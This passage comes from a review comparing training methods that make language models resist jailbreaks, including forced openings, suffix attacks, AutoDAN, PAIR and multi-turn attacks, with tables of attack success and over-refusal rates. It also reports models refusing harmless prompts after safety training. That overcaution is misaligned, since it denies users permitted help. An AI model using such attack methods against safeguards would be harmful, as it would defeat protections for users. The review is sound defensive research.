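| Imitation with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% |

Recovery examples account for most of the protection against forced openings. Adding the unlearning term helps more against the suffix and AutoDAN attacks. However, the researchers prepared both attacks on the original model and reused them, so neither was adapted to the trained models. None of the methods did much against multi-turn attacks on Llama. On Gemma 2 2B, W-DOOR cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 55.4% to 34.7%, while DPO cut it to 44.6%. DPO also lowered Gemma's HellaSwag accuracy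 more, from 53.6% to 47.8%, compared with 50.7% for W-DOOR.

The effect on over-refusal is harder to judge. The paper reports XSTest refusal rates of 40.9% for the original Llama, 45.6% after DPO, 40.7% after DOOR and 44.0% after W-DOOR, and describes the test as 350 safe prompts. Some of the paper's rates are impossible with 350 prompts, but all twelve match a whole number of refusals out of 450. As with Adversarial Preference Learning, the researchers probably ran the full set of 450, so the rates would include refusals of its 200 unsafe prompts.

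An outside test supports this reading. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, found that W-DOOR raised Gemma's over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 9%, whereas Zhao and colleagues report a rate of 42.2% for the original Gemma. It also found that W-DOOR resisted attacks inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model learns to switch to a refusal after innocent text because some of the randomly cut "harmful" openings contain nothing harmful yet.

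### One set of examples, several losses

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* better tests whether the contrast itself is at fault, because it applies several losses to the same 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote refusals with reasons, and a Llama model without safeguards wrote the harmful answers. Training also included 1,000 ordinary conversations but no jailbreak prompts. The paper's own method, Safe Unlearning, combines NPO with training the model to imitate the refusals, much like DOOR without the harmful openings.

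The comparison also includes circuit breakers, a method that changes the model's internal activity on harmful text until it no longer resembles the original activity. The table shows attack success rates on 100 new harmful requests and refusals of XSTest's 250 safe prompts:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, suffix | Llama, PAIR | Llama, XSTest refusals | Mistral 7B, suffix | Mistral, PAIR | Mistral, XSTest refusals |
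|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 73% | 80% | 4.0% | 87% | 73% | 2.8% |
| Imitating refusals | 68% | 69% | 4.4% | 84% | 65% | 5.6% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 34% | 48% | 8.8% | 28% | 41% | 17.6% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 2% | 14% | 35.6% | 1% | 25% | 24.4% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4% | 15% | 29.6% | 5% | 26% | 7.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 7% | 5.2% | 1% | 19% | 10.0% |

Imitation barely helped against these attacks, so the harmful answers were clearly worth using. But DPO with a small $\beta$ resisted attacks about as well as Safe Unlearning. This weakens the claim that DPO's loss can't produce a robust model, and suggests that Zhao and colleagues' choice of $\beta$ limited DPO's robustness. The evidence against DPO is stronger on over-refusal, though Safe Unlearning was clearly better only on Mistral. On Llama, circuit breakers gave similar protection with far fewer refusals.

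Recovery examples may also be less necessary than they seem. Before safety training, a short forced opening worked on Llama 87% of the time. It never worked after Safe Unlearning or DPO with a small $\beta$, although neither method trained the model on harmful openings. The longer openings in Qi and colleagues' tests might be harder to resist.

The paper attributes the gains to similarities among harmful answers. Jailbreaks change the request much more than the answer, and answers to different harmful requests share phrases and steps and form a cluster in the model's internal activity. Making some of these answers less likely therefore makes others less likely too, which the paper calls a ripple effect. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions about related subjects.

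The effect is weaker when harmful answers have little in common. PAIR often succeeded with requests for propaganda, which a model can write in many different ways. Biased judgements and requests whose harm depends on context also caused failures. *SafeLLM* (2025) reports that tracing harmful text to particular tokens and unlearning those led to lower attack success rates than Safe Unlearning on several older models.

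### Separate weights for reasoning and answer

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, about 15% of a model's failures combined safe reasoning with an unsafe answer, or the reverse. Ordinary DPO treats the whole response as one unit, so it makes the safe reasoning less likely along with the unsafe answer that follows.

The method first fine-tunes a model on worked reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests. The model then writes several responses to each disguised harmful prompt from WildJailbreak, and a judge model scores the reasoning, the answer and the whole response for harm. Two responses form a pair if their overall scores differ enough. The loss is:

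$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AW}} = w_r\,\mathcal{L}^{\,r}_{\text{DPO}} + w_a\,\mathcal{L}^{\,a}_{\text{DPO}}, \qquad w_r = \frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}, \quad w_a = \frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}$$

The superscripts $r$ and $a$ mark the DPO loss on the reasoning and on the answer, and $d_r$ and $d_a$ are the differences in harm between the chosen and rejected versions of each. If the rejected reasoning scores one point worse than the chosen reasoning, and the rejected answer four points worse than the chosen answer, the answer gets 80% of the weight.

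Across 20 kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate on Llama 2 7B was 9.1% after DPO and 3.4% after the weighted version. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 3.8% and 0.9%. Most of the weighted version's advantage came from prompts in other languages, where Llama 2's rate after DPO was 26.4%. On two newer Llama models, the rate was already about 1% after DPO, and weighting lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

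The paper also reports that the weighted version preserves general ability better, most of all on Mistral, where accuracy on MMLU was 54.7% compared with 41.45% for DPO. But the DPO rows for Mistral and Llama 2 have identical accuracy and standard deviation, so one of them is probably a copying error. The main comparisons don't include over-refusal.

Another experiment reused the pairs from Llama 2 to train the other three models. Attacks on these models succeeded 1.7% to 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% to 0.9% when each model trained on its own responses. Reusing pairs skips the slowest part of the process but leaves the models somewhat less safe.

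### Learning from the plain request

A model that complies with a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt will often refuse the same request when it is asked plainly. Consistency training uses that refusal as the target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested two versions, one that trained models to give the same output for both prompts and one that trained them to have the same internal activity. Matching outputs protected better against jailbreaks, but matching internal activity had almost no effect on how often models refused harmless requests.

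Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replace the fixed target with new responses throughout training. The model answers the jailbroken prompt $\tilde{x}$. A frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then reads the plain request $x$ and gives a probability for each token of that answer. Training lowers the difference:

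$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model begins to comply with a token that has a probability of 0.6 under the model and 0.01 under the frozen copy. Then $\delta_t$ is about 4.1, and training makes the token less likely. If the model instead opens with a refusal token that has a probability of 0.3 under the model and 0.95 under the copy, $\delta_t$ is about −1.2, and training makes the token more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to collect or label harmful answers, although the model writes some while the jailbreaks still work. Those answers act much like rejected responses, with a separate correction for each token.

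Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests with PAIR jailbreaks. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate its own earlier refusals. Both methods nearly eliminated successes by a fixed set of new jailbreaks. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each finished model and allowed it up to 40 attempts per request:

| Model | Attack success, untrained | Imitation | On-policy | MATH-500, untrained | Imitation | On-policy |
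|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

This is a harder test than reusing attacks made for the original model, and the on-policy results are very strong. The imitation figures are less certain because the main text gives roughly 12% and 4% for the two Qwen models, while the appendix gives 16.9% and 12.0%.

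The claim of minimal capability loss doesn't hold for Qwen3 8B, which lost over 21 percentage points on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and 19 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Imitation did far more damage to gpt-oss-20b, but it used a learning rate ten times higher, which could explain part of the difference. Han and colleagues say that imitation also made gpt-oss-20b refuse more, but they measured over-refusal rates in a separate experiment on safety warnings. Because every training request here was harmful, a model could learn to refuse any role-play.

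The method also depends on the original model refusing the plain request. If the model explains how to commit a crime when asked directly, consistency training has no refusal to copy. Han and colleagues did not compare consistency training with DPO.

### What each method requires

Some methods need more harmful text and others need more computing:

| Method | Harmful answers | Who checks or scores them | New samples during training |
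|---|---|---|---|
| DOOR and W-DOOR | 400, from a jailbroken copy | People | No |
| Safe Unlearning | 100, from a model without safeguards | People | No |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | The model's own, under attack | A judge model, three scores each | No |
| On-policy consistency training | None collected | Nobody; a frozen copy gives probabilities | Yes, 3 to 8 per prompt |

Consistency training avoids the risk of storing dangerous text and the errors of a judge, but its three jailbreak runs took about 16 hours in total, compared with about 20 minutes for imitation. Unlike Safe Unlearning and DOOR, it also requires a jailbreak paired with each plain request.

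A developer who already has harmful answers could start by tuning $\beta$ in DPO, as long as they also check how many safe prompts the model refuses.
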